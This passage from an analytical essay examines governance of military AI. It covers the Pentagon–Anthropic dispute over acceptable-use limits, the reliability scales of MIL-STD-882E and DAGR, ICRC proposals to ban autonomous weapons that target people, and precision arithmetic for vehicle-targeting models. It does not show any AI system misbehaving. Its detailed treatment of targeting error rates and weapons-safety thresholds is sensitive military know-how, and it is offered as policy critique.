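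The pressure for speed has continued. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a plan of 30 November to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters and to have a first version working by October 2027.

### Suppliers' rules reach the military

An acceptable-use policy lists what a company's customers may not do with its product. It is a form of civilian governance, and in one respect it is stronger than the NIST framework, because the customer agrees to it by contract. An AI company can also enforce it technically by training the model to refuse certain requests. A ministry that adopts no civilian framework can still be bound by its supplier's policy.

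Some of these limits are moral or commercial, such as a refusal to take part in surveillance, while others are closer to engineering limits. If a company has never tested its language model for choosing targets, a ban on that use, like the boundary of an operational design domain, marks where nobody has shown that the product works. "Any lawful use" wording removes both kinds of limit without giving the buyer any new evidence that the model works.

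### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The conflict reached a crisis point with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Pentagon had used Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls Claude the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems at the time of the dispute. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models available.

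The disagreement began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days.

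Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum. Anthropic had refused the contract term, and the company could "alter system guardrails and model weights". One of its executives had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which Michael said "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". According to press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

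Anthropic suggested that the episode reflected a misunderstanding, and said it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" in Claude. It also argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. The government went well beyond ending a contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, "even if unrelated to the military".

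Hegseth had used two statutes, which led to two lawsuits. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside the designation under the narrower statute on 27 August 2026. She called the government's record "slim" and found that the designation was punishment for public criticism, according to The Next Web's *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her view that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate".

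On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It rests on a 2018 procurement security law covering the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition requires no bad motive. It also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its advocacy, and so had not violated Anthropic's freedom of speech (Bot Mutiny).

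Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate subversion. In her view, Congress did not intend the statute to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

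Her reading seems better for procurement. The Pentagon has good reason to avoid a supplier whose terms it can't accept, and it could always buy elsewhere. A security label that also stops other contractors from using the product gives it much more leverage than it needs to avoid that supplier. CCIA, a technology industry association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply-chain risk. Under the majority's reading, a company that openly restricts a dangerous use may be worse off than one that never raises the subject.

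The majority had a serious answer to Anthropic's point about the kill switch. It reasoned that even without one, the company shapes how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The Pentagon could reduce that dependence by keeping a fixed version on its own computers, but the strategy's 30-day rule pushes it to take each new release, including any changes Claude's maker has made.

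As a less drastic remedy, the strategy also requires programme managers to build AI systems from parts that another firm can replace without the main contractor's help. If the Pentagon could change models in a week, one company's refusal would hardly matter. In practice it takes longer, and MeriTalk reports that Michael said in June 2026 that the move away from Anthropic was about two-thirds complete.

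Neither ruling is final. The government said it would appeal against the California decision. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). In early December the designation under the 2018 law still appeared to be in force.

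### A civilian rule in defence contracts

While the Pentagon was removing suppliers' conditions, it added one from civilian procurement. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes a memorandum of 20 October 2026 from John Tenaglia, who heads the Pentagon's contracting policy. It carries out a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and a White House budget office memorandum that applies the order to agencies' purchases of large language models. The order contains two "unbiased AI" principles:

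- **Truth-seeking.** A model should answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** A model should be nonpartisan, and its developers should not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into its answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

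Tenaglia tells buyers that compliance is mandatory and supplies three templates to achieve it. In the first, the office that wants the model selects the transparency requirements that suit the purchase. The second is wording for the invitation to bid, listing the documents vendors must provide as evidence of compliance. The third is wording for the contract, which can go into the statement of work. Buyers can adapt all three to the risk and context, but they must obtain enough information to judge whether the model complies.

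Suppose an army headquarters uses a language model to summarise intelligence reports about a building. Two informants say it is a barracks, while a third says a school moved in last month. A model that acknowledges uncertainty should report the disagreement instead of choosing the majority view. The truth-seeking principle is a sensible military requirement for this use, even though the White House also wrote it for civil agencies. The neutrality principle matters less here, since a summary of who is in a building seldom involves party politics.

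The principles are an incomplete test of military AI. They apply to language models, so they don't cover the munition's image-recognition model. It is also unclear how far they apply to national security systems, which the White House's two memoranda of April 2025 exempt. The term "ideological" is open to dispute, since the Pentagon may see ideology in a model's refusal to draw up a list of targets that its developer considers a safety measure.

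The documents may also contain little information. Harper reports that the guidance calls for less information from vendors further removed from the original developer. A defence contractor that builds the headquarters tool on another company's model may know very little about how that company trained it. Still, the method is stronger than most of what the Pentagon has done with NIST's framework. DAGR prompts project teams to think about a risk, whereas these templates require vendors to hand over documents if they want the contract.

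### Lawful use and reliable systems

"Any lawful use" wording covers what the buyer may do with the product but does not address its error rate. For example, it would be lawful to use the munition against an enemy tank, but that doesn't show that its model can recognise a tank in dust.

International humanitarian law sets some minimum of reliability through its rules on distinction and precaution, but it does not specify an acceptable error rate. A commander can weigh a risk only if someone has measured it, and a lawyer who approves the munition for use near a village needs the same test results as the engineer.

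The Department of War replies that troops will find faults faster than committees. Hegseth wants "continuous field experimentation", in which operators use AI, feedback comes within days, and updates arrive faster than the enemy can adapt. Ender's Foundry, another of his seven projects, builds simulations that could reveal some faults before anyone is at risk. CDAO officials also told GAO that they use policy "sandboxes", in which several agencies check particular uses of AI for safety or performance problems.

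That reply works well for a tool on GenAI.mil. If it drafts a poor supply report, an officer notices and the developers fix the problem the same week. The reply works much less well for weapons, because a mistaken attack can kill people before anyone learns from it, and the crew may never find out that the vehicle they hit was a tractor. Rare faults are especially hard to catch, however quickly the results come back. A fault that occurs once in 500 attacks has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a trial of 50 (0.998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.90).

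The Pentagon could meet this objection without giving suppliers a veto. A contract could allow any lawful use and require the company to state the conditions in which it has tested the model, the error rates it found, and the uses it has never tested. Commanders could still use the model outside those conditions, but they would know they were doing so. The October templates already require vendors to supply documents on neutrality, and a similar clause could require this information.

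## The case that voluntary frameworks are too weak for weapons

The Pentagon's leaders want fewer conditions on military AI, but two groups of critics think the existing frameworks are already too weak. Safety engineers worry that AI frameworks will displace stricter rules that defence has had for decades. Humanitarian organisations object that anyone managing a weapon's risks has already assumed that a state may use it. Satisfying one group would not satisfy the other, because whether a weapon is reliable and whether it is legal are separate questions.

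### Safety terms without safety limits

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the research organisation AI Now Institute, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism" in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). The term means keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while dropping its content. They think the missing content is an answer to the question "How safe is safe enough?"

Khlaaf and Myers West describe a traditional practice in which a society first decides how much harm it will tolerate from a technology. That decision becomes a risk threshold, and engineers then have to show that a particular system stays under it. Their model for this practice is Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that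 people accept in everyday life. He thought a technologist's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now choose the limit as well as measure the risk.

One of their examples is the safety case, which traditionally contains evidence that a system meets an existing limit. They argue that Google DeepMind's safety framework uses the safety case to help set the target, so the company partly sets the standard it then has to meet. Another example is "red-teaming", which in cybersecurity is a staged attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds. In AI it usually means prompting a model until it produces something harmful. That can be useful, but it doesn't show that a model is fit for a particular weapon. An official who sees these familiar terms may approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

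Khlaaf and Myers West mainly criticise AI companies and the general tests those companies use to measure what their models can do. They don't single out DAGR, the Pentagon's voluntary risk guide, although they want governments to abandon "hollow 'responsible' and 'trustworthy' frameworks". DAGR is more concrete than most of what they criticise, since its users have to list the risks of a specific system. But it lets the decision maker set the risk limit, so their main objection applies to it too.

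### "Improbable" and "very unlikely"

American weapons engineers stand to lose MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard. GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists the edition of 27 September 2023 as current. The standard includes example probability levels, which engineers combine with the severity of a mishap to get a risk rating. The table compares the standard's ratings for a mishap that could kill someone with DAGR's scores for an "extreme" consequence.

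| MIL-STD-882E level | Example probability | MIL-STD-882E rating | DAGR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10% or more | High | 4 up to about 20%, higher above that |
| Probable | 1% to 10% | High | 4 |
| Occasional | 0.1% to 1% | High | 4 |
| Remote | One in a million to 0.1% | Serious | 4 |
| Improbable | Less than one in a million | Medium | 4 |

DAGR's "very unlikely" band, about 0 to 20%, covers four of the five military probability levels and part of the fifth. The top of that band is 200,000 times the upper limit of the military "improbable" level.

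The two scales measure different things, so this doesn't mean DAGR allows 200,000 times as much danger. The military levels describe the chance that a hazard causes a mishap during the life of one item, such as a munition. DAGR's bands describe the chance of any unwelcome event, including bad publicity or a loss of funding. Nobody can estimate the chance of a budget cut to one in a million, so wide bands are reasonable for such events.

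DAGR also has no fixed unit of time or equipment, which is a bigger problem for accidents. Suppose each loitering munition has a 0.2% chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a tank and killing the people inside. Under MIL-STD-882E the accident is "occasional", and the rating is High. If the army launches 1,000 munitions a month, it should expect two such accidents a month, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. A DAGR user following the guide correctly would call the accident "very unlikely" when considering a single munition and "very likely" when considering a month of operations. If the chance were one in a million per munition, the army would expect one such accident every 83 years at the same launch rate.

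MIL-STD-882E doesn't forbid the more dangerous munition either, since a sufficiently senior official may accept a High risk. Its full set of numbers appears only as an example in an appendix. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on defence purchasing, only Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory when a contract cites the standard without naming particular tasks. Section 4 does define "improbable" as generally less than one in a million, a convention that began in munitions work and was later adopted by a committee. The standard's advantage over DAGR is that the official sees different ratings for 0.2% and one in a million.

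Other safety standards have firmer limits. Safety integrity levels cap how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. In the version that Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce, the lowest level allows failure 1% to 10% of the time, and the highest allows 0.001% to 0.01%. If the munition had to break off its attack 1,000 times because a person walked into view, the function that makes it do so could fail up to 100 times at the lowest level but would probably not fail once at the highest. A 15% failure rate would be too high for even the lowest level, although DAGR would class the failure as "very unlikely".

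These levels come from civil industrial engineering, where they apply, for example, to emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants. So the weakness that Khlaaf and Myers West describe arises because the newer AI frameworks, including NIST's, let users choose their own limits, not because the frameworks have civilian origins.

### Have AI frameworks replaced the older rules?

On paper, the US Department of Defense's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* leaves all mandatory rules in force. A programme manager who completed DAGR but skipped MIL-STD-882E would be breaking the rules unless someone had waived the standard.

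The Barrier Removal Board created in January 2026 could waive MIL-STD-882E, though, because the standard rests on Pentagon instructions. The board could set DAGR aside just as easily, which suggests that pressure for speed threatens the older rules more than a competing framework does. A civil standard might also replace MIL-STD-882E openly. In 2024 a Pentagon working group was due to recommend whether to revise it, cancel it in favour of a non-government standard, or replace parts of it with references to such standards. Replacing it would not necessarily weaken safety requirements, since a non-government standard can be as strict as a military one.

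Displacement is more plausible for software that people don't think of as a weapon. MIL-STD-882E covers software, but a headquarters that buys a language model to summarise intelligence may treat it as office equipment and rely on the supplier's general test scores. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise Task Force Lima, the Pentagon group that studied generative AI, for evaluating models' broad capabilities instead of starting from established safety practice. The task force's work ended with the creation of an office for "rapid user-centric experimentation".

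They also cite press reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used commercial language models to transcribe and translate intercepted Arabic, although such models were known to be weak in that language. Another tool estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children without phones. Ordinary hazard analysis would start with what happens if the count is too low. A general benchmark score would not reveal the problem, because the algorithm might work exactly as designed.

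### Old methods and learned software

Defence officials can reply that the older methods do not fit learned software, because developers often can't trace a requirement to a particular part of the model. Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, listed immature testing methods and a shortage of qualified staff among his office's constraints. Proving a failure rate of one in a million for image recognition in combat would also take far more trials than any programme could run.

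That answers part of the engineers' argument. The difficulty of proving that a weapon is safe enough is a good reason to develop new kinds of evidence, but it doesn't make a higher accident rate acceptable. If nobody can show that the munition meets its limit, the ministry can narrow its use or decline to field it, as the British directive already requires where too much doubt remains.

Comparing AI with people is a more difficult point of disagreement. The British directive allows such comparisons, but Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a safety limit because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A flawed model may mistake every tractor of a certain shape for a tank, on the same day and in every munition that carries the model, whereas a tired soldier may misidentify only one.

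This is a good reason not to rely on averages alone. But refusing the comparison altogether could also lead to more deaths, if the AI makes far fewer mistakes than the soldiers who would otherwise choose the targets. A sensible rule would require the munition to do better than those soldiers and also cap the failures that could affect a whole stock of munitions at once.

Khlaaf and Myers West want elected bodies, courts and civil society to settle the limits, which they accept could take years or decades. Ministries are buying AI weapons now, so they need interim limits. The obvious source is the older standards. The British approach, which keeps defence rules and adds AI requirements, comes closer to this than DAGR does.

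### Weapons that no safeguard makes acceptable

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the law of armed conflict, wants treaty rules that ban some autonomous weapons outright and restrict the rest. Risk management can't impose such a ban, because one team following NIST's framework may cancel a project to avoid a risk, while another team with a higher risk tolerance may go ahead with the same weapon.

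The details are in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which proposes two additions to a draft text that states have been discussing:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact triggers, or whose target profile represents people.
- A limit on the remaining autonomous weapons, which could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.

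The second rule excludes things that are military targets only because of how someone is using them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. An autonomous weapon might recognise the bus correctly and still attack it after the soldiers have left. Earlier drafts of the text contained this limit, but negotiators had removed it by July 2026.

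The loitering munition would probably comply with both rules as long as it searches only for armoured vehicles. Suppose the software firm then retrains it to find pickup trucks that fighters use, or soldiers on foot. Under DAGR, each change would add some risks to the list, and the new model might score better if it made fewer mistakes. Under the ICRC's rules, both changes would be illegal regardless of the error rate.

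The ICRC gives several reasons for the ban on targeting people. It has difficulty imagining realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects armed groups and criminals to get hold of them, and police forces to adopt them even though human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

The first of those reasons is itself a judgement about risk. A developer might one day build a model that recognises a surrendering soldier more reliably than people do, which would weaken that objection. But better recognition, however well tested, would not stop the weapons from spreading. It would also not persuade anyone who shares the moral objection of the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president, who called "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" a "moral red line" in a joint appeal in August 2026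 (Al-Monitor, 2026).

In its earlier position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2021) said that policy standards and good-practice guidance could complement new law. It also argues that a treaty would help industry because clear rules would spare developers "costly redesigns" (ICRC). Japan's defence ministry made much the same argument for its legal review.

### The UN talks after November 2026

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft elements of an instrument but left open whether it would be binding. The group provisionally agreed to describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human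 intervention (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)).

Support for negotiating on that draft grew quickly. Brazil spoke for 42 countries in September 2025, and a year later more than 70 countries supported negotiating, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 130 countries that have at some point supported a binding instrument.

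The convention's review conference in November 2026 was the main opportunity to turn that support into treaty negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) describes two plans before states. Seven countries wanted 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end.

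Neither plan was adopted in that form. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate a treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Under the compromise that ended the conference on 21 November, the experts will draft an international instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it should be binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay.

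The compromise moves the talks from listing elements to drafting an instrument. But a protocol would still need consensus, and a government that opposes binding rules can wait until 2028 to object. Even if every state agreed, each would be bound only after ratifying the protocol. Weapons that ministries order in the next few years will therefore almost certainly reach troops before any new treaty applies to them.

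### Existing law and faster guidance

At the conference, Russia contended that international humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The claim that existing law is already binding is a fairly good reply to the charge that risk frameworks take a weapon's legality for granted, because a framework can leave legality aside if lawyers have already dealt with it. Japan's guideline follows this order. The legal review is needed because an indiscriminate weapon is unlawful even if its DAGR score is low.

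The reply is much weaker against the ICRC's actual proposal. IHL has no specific rule against a machine that selects enemy soldiers by itself, so a legal review that applies existing law correctly could approve the kind of weapon the ICRC most wants to ban. Existing law also doesn't answer the safety engineers' objection, because it sets no maximum failure rate.

Ministries can use the difficulty of testing learned software against the engineers, but it weakens their case here. The draft text would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ICRC sees this as applying the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons. A ministry that argues nobody can yet predict how its model will behave in combat therefore also gives lawyers a reason to reject the weapon.

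The remaining reply is that ministries can revise guidance faster than states can revise a treaty. The slow progress of the UN talks supports this, and ministries have designed their documents to be revised. The Pentagon, for example, planned to expand DAGR for particular groups of users. But the revisions have been slow, and both the Pentagon's fuller AI risk framework and Britain's two-year review of its directive appear to be overdue. The fastest change so far was the American strategy of January 2026, which loosened requirements.

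Being easy to revise is an advantage for technical standards, since test methods and failure limits should change as models improve. Humanitarian groups see it as part of the problem, because a ministry can drop a voluntary limit in the middle of a war, when the limit matters most. A treaty could still leave the technical detail to guidance. The draft text already calls for autonomous weapons to be adequately predictable and reliable, and to be tested in realistic and variable conditions. Ministries could update what counts as "adequately" every year without reopening the question of whether a machine may choose to attack a person.

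## Can a risk framework handle intended harm?

Even if a treaty one day bans some autonomous weapons, ministries will go on buying others, and they need a way to account for the people those weapons injure. The civilian frameworks don't include one. Under NIST's framework, injury to people is a harm that users should reduce. If the loitering munition destroys a tank, it will probably kill the crew, so a literal reading of the framework would rank a munition that works below one that never detonates and harms nobody.

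Ministries have tried three ways to adapt risk frameworks to intended harm: separating harmful effects from intended military ones, counting only unintended or unlawful harm, and having lawyers decide which harm is permissible. All three help, but none is enough alone, largely because engineers need lawyers to tell them what to count, and lawyers need the resulting numbers.

### Zero risk of human harm

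The sample acceptance rule in the US Department of Defense's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* makes no exception for intended harm. It includes the condition that there is "zero risk of human and environmental harm". The guide is meant for military AI in general, and the ethical principles it builds on cover combat as well as office work. But no munition with a live warhead can meet the zero-risk condition, because harming people is part of its purpose.

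The condition is still too strict if "human" is read as "civilian". A munition that explodes a few hundred metres from a village puts the people there at some risk, however good its model is. IHL doesn't require that risk to be zero, so a ministry applying DAGR's condition strictly would have to give up many lawful attacks. DAGR's scoring also can't represent zero risk, because its lowest score is 1.

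Every weapon would fail to meet this threshold, so good and bad munitions would go to the same senior official, who would learn nothing from the failure.

The rule is only an example, and decision makers may write their own. The guide's other example only sets limits on the scores, and a weapon could meet those limits. A weapons team will probably delete the zero-harm condition, the only part of the sample rule that mentions harm to people.

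### Separating harm from military effect

The British directive keeps injuries in the assessment. Under paragraph 52, Ministry of Defence teams must identify everyone an AI system affects, such as staff, civilians and "targets of military action". Teams then assess the effects on each group, repeating this for each level of autonomy. They should minimise "unnecessary physical harm", but paragraph 55 distinguishes harmful effects from "the intended military effects of certain capabilities".

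For the munition, the death of a tank crew is an intended military effect, and the death of a farmer on a tractor is a harmful one. The team still has to consider the crew because they stay on the list of affected people. By the time the munition dives, the crew might have climbed out and raised their hands, and harm to them would then be unnecessary and illegal. A framework that left out enemy soldiers would not cover this case.

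The weak point is the word "intended", because what it covers depends on how the team describes the weapon. If the team writes that the munition "destroys armoured vehicles", an attack on a tractor is clearly a harmful effect. If the team writes that it "destroys vehicles that the model classifies as armoured", the same tractor becomes an intended target when the model misclassifies it. A team could write the second description honestly, since it describes what the software does. The ministry could close the gap by having teams define intended effects by what the target actually is.

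A farmer standing next to the tank is a harder case. Nobody wants to hurt him, but the operator can see him. Paragraph 55 seems to place him among the "wider negative impacts", which the benefit of using AI should clearly outweigh. That sounds like the IHL rule of proportionality, but the two tests differ:

- IHL forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm is *excessive*. An attack whose harm roughly matches its military value may be lawful and still fail paragraph 55.
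- IHL counts only the "concrete and direct" military advantage of the attack. The directive leaves "positive benefit" undefined, so a team could include lower staff costs or faster planning, which a lawyer judging the attack would have to ignore.

The British test can therefore be stricter or looser than the law, depending on what the team counts. It is also recommended rather than required. Project teams do most of this work long before any attack, when they can say that farmers sometimes stand near tanks but not whether one will be there at the time of the attack.

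### Counting only unintended or unlawful harm

American weapons rules mostly distinguish intended from unintended harm. MIL-STD-882E, for example, limits mishaps to unintentional harm. A briefing from NDIA, an American defence industry association, explains that the word "unplanned" was added to the definition of a hazard to emphasise that people don't typically plan mishaps. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) likewise aims to minimise failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

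This gives engineers something to count. The count includes the tractor but not the destroyed tank, so a lower count is always better, as in a civilian framework. The directive doesn't rely on the count alone. CDAO notes that users must also follow the law of war and that the weapon must have performed appropriately under realistic conditions.

However, unintended harm and unlawful harm are different things:

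| What happens | Unintended? | Unlawful? |
|---|---|---|
| The munition destroys a tank and kills its crew | No | No |
| The model mistakes a tractor for a tank, although the army took every feasible precaution | Yes | Probably not |
| The blast kills a farmer whom the operator had seen beside the tank | Foreseen, but not the aim | Only if the harm was excessive or the army could feasibly have avoided it |
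| An operator sends the munition against soldiers who have surrendered | No | Yes |

A ministry that counts only unintended harm will leave out the cases involving surrendering soldiers. If it counts only unlawful harm, it may leave out most of the tractor cases, and the engineers will never hear about the fault that caused them.

It would be better to count by victim. The total would include every death or injury among people whom the law protects from attack, such as civilians and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, whether or not anyone intended it. It would include the farmer beside the tank, marked as expected, and leave out only lawful targets. Somebody would then have to find out who the victims were. That is easy on a test range, where the testers placed the vehicles themselves, but after a real attack it could take investigators weeks.

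The Pentagon has had an occasion to change the wording of Directive 3000.09. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update.

### Leaving permissible harm to lawyers

Japan's legal review best addresses the worry that someone will approve an illegal weapon because its accident rate is low, since the review rejects illegal weapons before the risk assessment.

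The British Ministry of Defence is more reluctant to reject a concept. In its cover note to JSP 936, it says that compliance depends on *how* an AI system does something, not *what* it does. It accepts that some concepts may be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it "much more likely" that a team could find an acceptable way. Teams must take legal advice at the start of each British project and at later stages where it is relevant, so the practical difference may be smaller than the wording suggests.

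A legal review approves a weapon, not the attacks people later make with it. Japan's Ministry of Defense allows for this in its question on proportionality. Reviewers ask whether the concept includes measures to prevent attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. They don't ask how much harm would be excessive, which they couldn't answer.

Suppose an attack on a vehicle will probably kill one civilian asleep in a house beside the road. If the vehicle is an empty fuel truck on its way to be repaired, most commanders would probably call the attack excessive. If it is a rocket launcher about to fire into a town, they probably wouldn't. The weapon, its error rate and the expected death are the same in both cases. A fixed limit of one expected death would allow both attacks, and a limit of zero would forbid both, including the one that might save the town. That judgment can also change within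 the hour, for example if the launcher runs out of rockets. Military advantage and civilian lives have no common unit, so a ministry cannot specify in a contract how many deaths a given advantage would justify.

The US military once used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed a superior's approval. The number varied between campaigns and was sometimes zero. It resembled a fixed limit but only triggered escalation. Critics argue that any such figure makes deaths below it start to look acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped it from its doctrine by 2018.

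AI could bring back the same problem in a less visible form. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that civilian protection may gradually weaken as states "treat probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment". A screen that shows "expected civilian deaths: 0.8" looks like an answer to the legal question but covers only half of it. Experts at a meeting described by DCAF (2026), a Geneva centre for security governance, broadly agreed that software can help model blast radius, damage and timing but should not replace human decisions.

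Fixed limits still have two good uses. A ministry can set a ceiling stricter than the law, such as requiring an operator's approval for any attack when someone is within 200 metres of the target. An attack that complies with this rule may still be unlawful. A framework can also limit errors in the estimates that commanders rely on, for instance how often a tool may report that a house is empty when people are inside.

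### Why 95% accuracy is not enough

Lawyers and commanders need to know how often a model is wrong, and a supplier may give them a single accuracy figure. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area, 20 of them military, and an image-recognition model is right 95% of the time on both military and civilian vehicles.

| | Flagged as military | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles | 19 | 1 | 20 |
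| Civilian vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 950 vehicles correctly, so the supplier's figure of 95% accuracy is true, but a model that never flagged anything would be 98% accurate. Only 19 of the 68 flagged vehicles, or 28%, are lawful targets, because there are so many civilian vehicles that the 5% wrongly flagged outnumber the military ones.

A better measure for this purpose is precision, the share of flagged vehicles that are military. Raising it from 28% to 95% while still finding 19 military vehicles would mean flagging only one civilian vehicle by mistake. The model's performance on military vehicles could stay as it is, but its error rate on civilian vehicles would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%, which the supplier's accuracy figure does not show.

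Precision depends on what share of the traffic is military. If 500 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same model would flag 475 of them and 25 civilian ones, for a precision of 95%. A supplier could truthfully report that result from a test range with this mix, and the army would then get 28% on a country road. The contract should therefore set separate limits on the share of military vehicles missed and the share of civilian vehicles wrongly flagged. Planners can use those two rates and the local traffic mix to calculate precision for each area, if the rates stay the same there.

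People who work on reconnaissance already describe performance in roughly this way. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes "high detection probabilities for objects and adequate false alarm rates" in its account of reliability. Whether a false alarm rate is adequate depends on what happens after a false alarm. An analyst who uses the model to choose which vehicles to look at has 68 to check instead of 1,000, and loses a little time on the 49 that were flagged by mistake. A munition that attacks everything it flags would hit those 49 civilian vehicles. IHL requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and a flag that is wrong 72% of the time justifies another look but does not meet that requirement.

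A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. Suppose a thermal sensor with its own model is also right 95% of the time, and the munition attacks only when both models classify a vehicle as military. On average, both would classify about 18 military vehicles and 2.5 civilian ones as military, which raises precision to about 88%. But if both models tend to mistake the same tractors for tanks, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

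Buyers should also be careful with measures that combine the two kinds of mistake. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026), which tests how language models classify violent events in West Africa, calculates how often a model labels an attack on civilians as a battle and how often it labels a battle as an attack on civilians. It then subtracts one rate from the other to show which error is more common. This is useful for detecting a political slant, but for the vehicle model the difference is 5% minus 5%, or zero, which would look neutral even though most of the flagged vehicles are civilian.

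None of these measures counts people. A wrongly flagged bus with 40 passengers and a wrongly flagged van with only a driver each count as one error. A commander deciding whether to use the munition near a bus route also needs an estimate of how many people are at risk.

### Bias when the mistake is an attack

Fairness has a reasonably clear meaning in personnel systems. If a model recommends soldiers for promotion, a tool that compares results by race or gender can show whether women get fewer recommendations than men with the same record. The list that Japan's ministry took from the Pentagon includes such tools.

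They are much less useful for targeting. Comparisons by gender don't apply to a system that identifies vehicles, such as tractors. Even for a system that looks for fighters, comparing how many men and women it flags would be misleading, because most fighters in most wars are men and a perfect model would flag more men. The useful comparison is between how often the model mistakes civilian men for fighters and how often it mistakes civilian women for fighters. DCAF reports that experts at its meeting were concerned about this error, the "over-identification of men as combatants".

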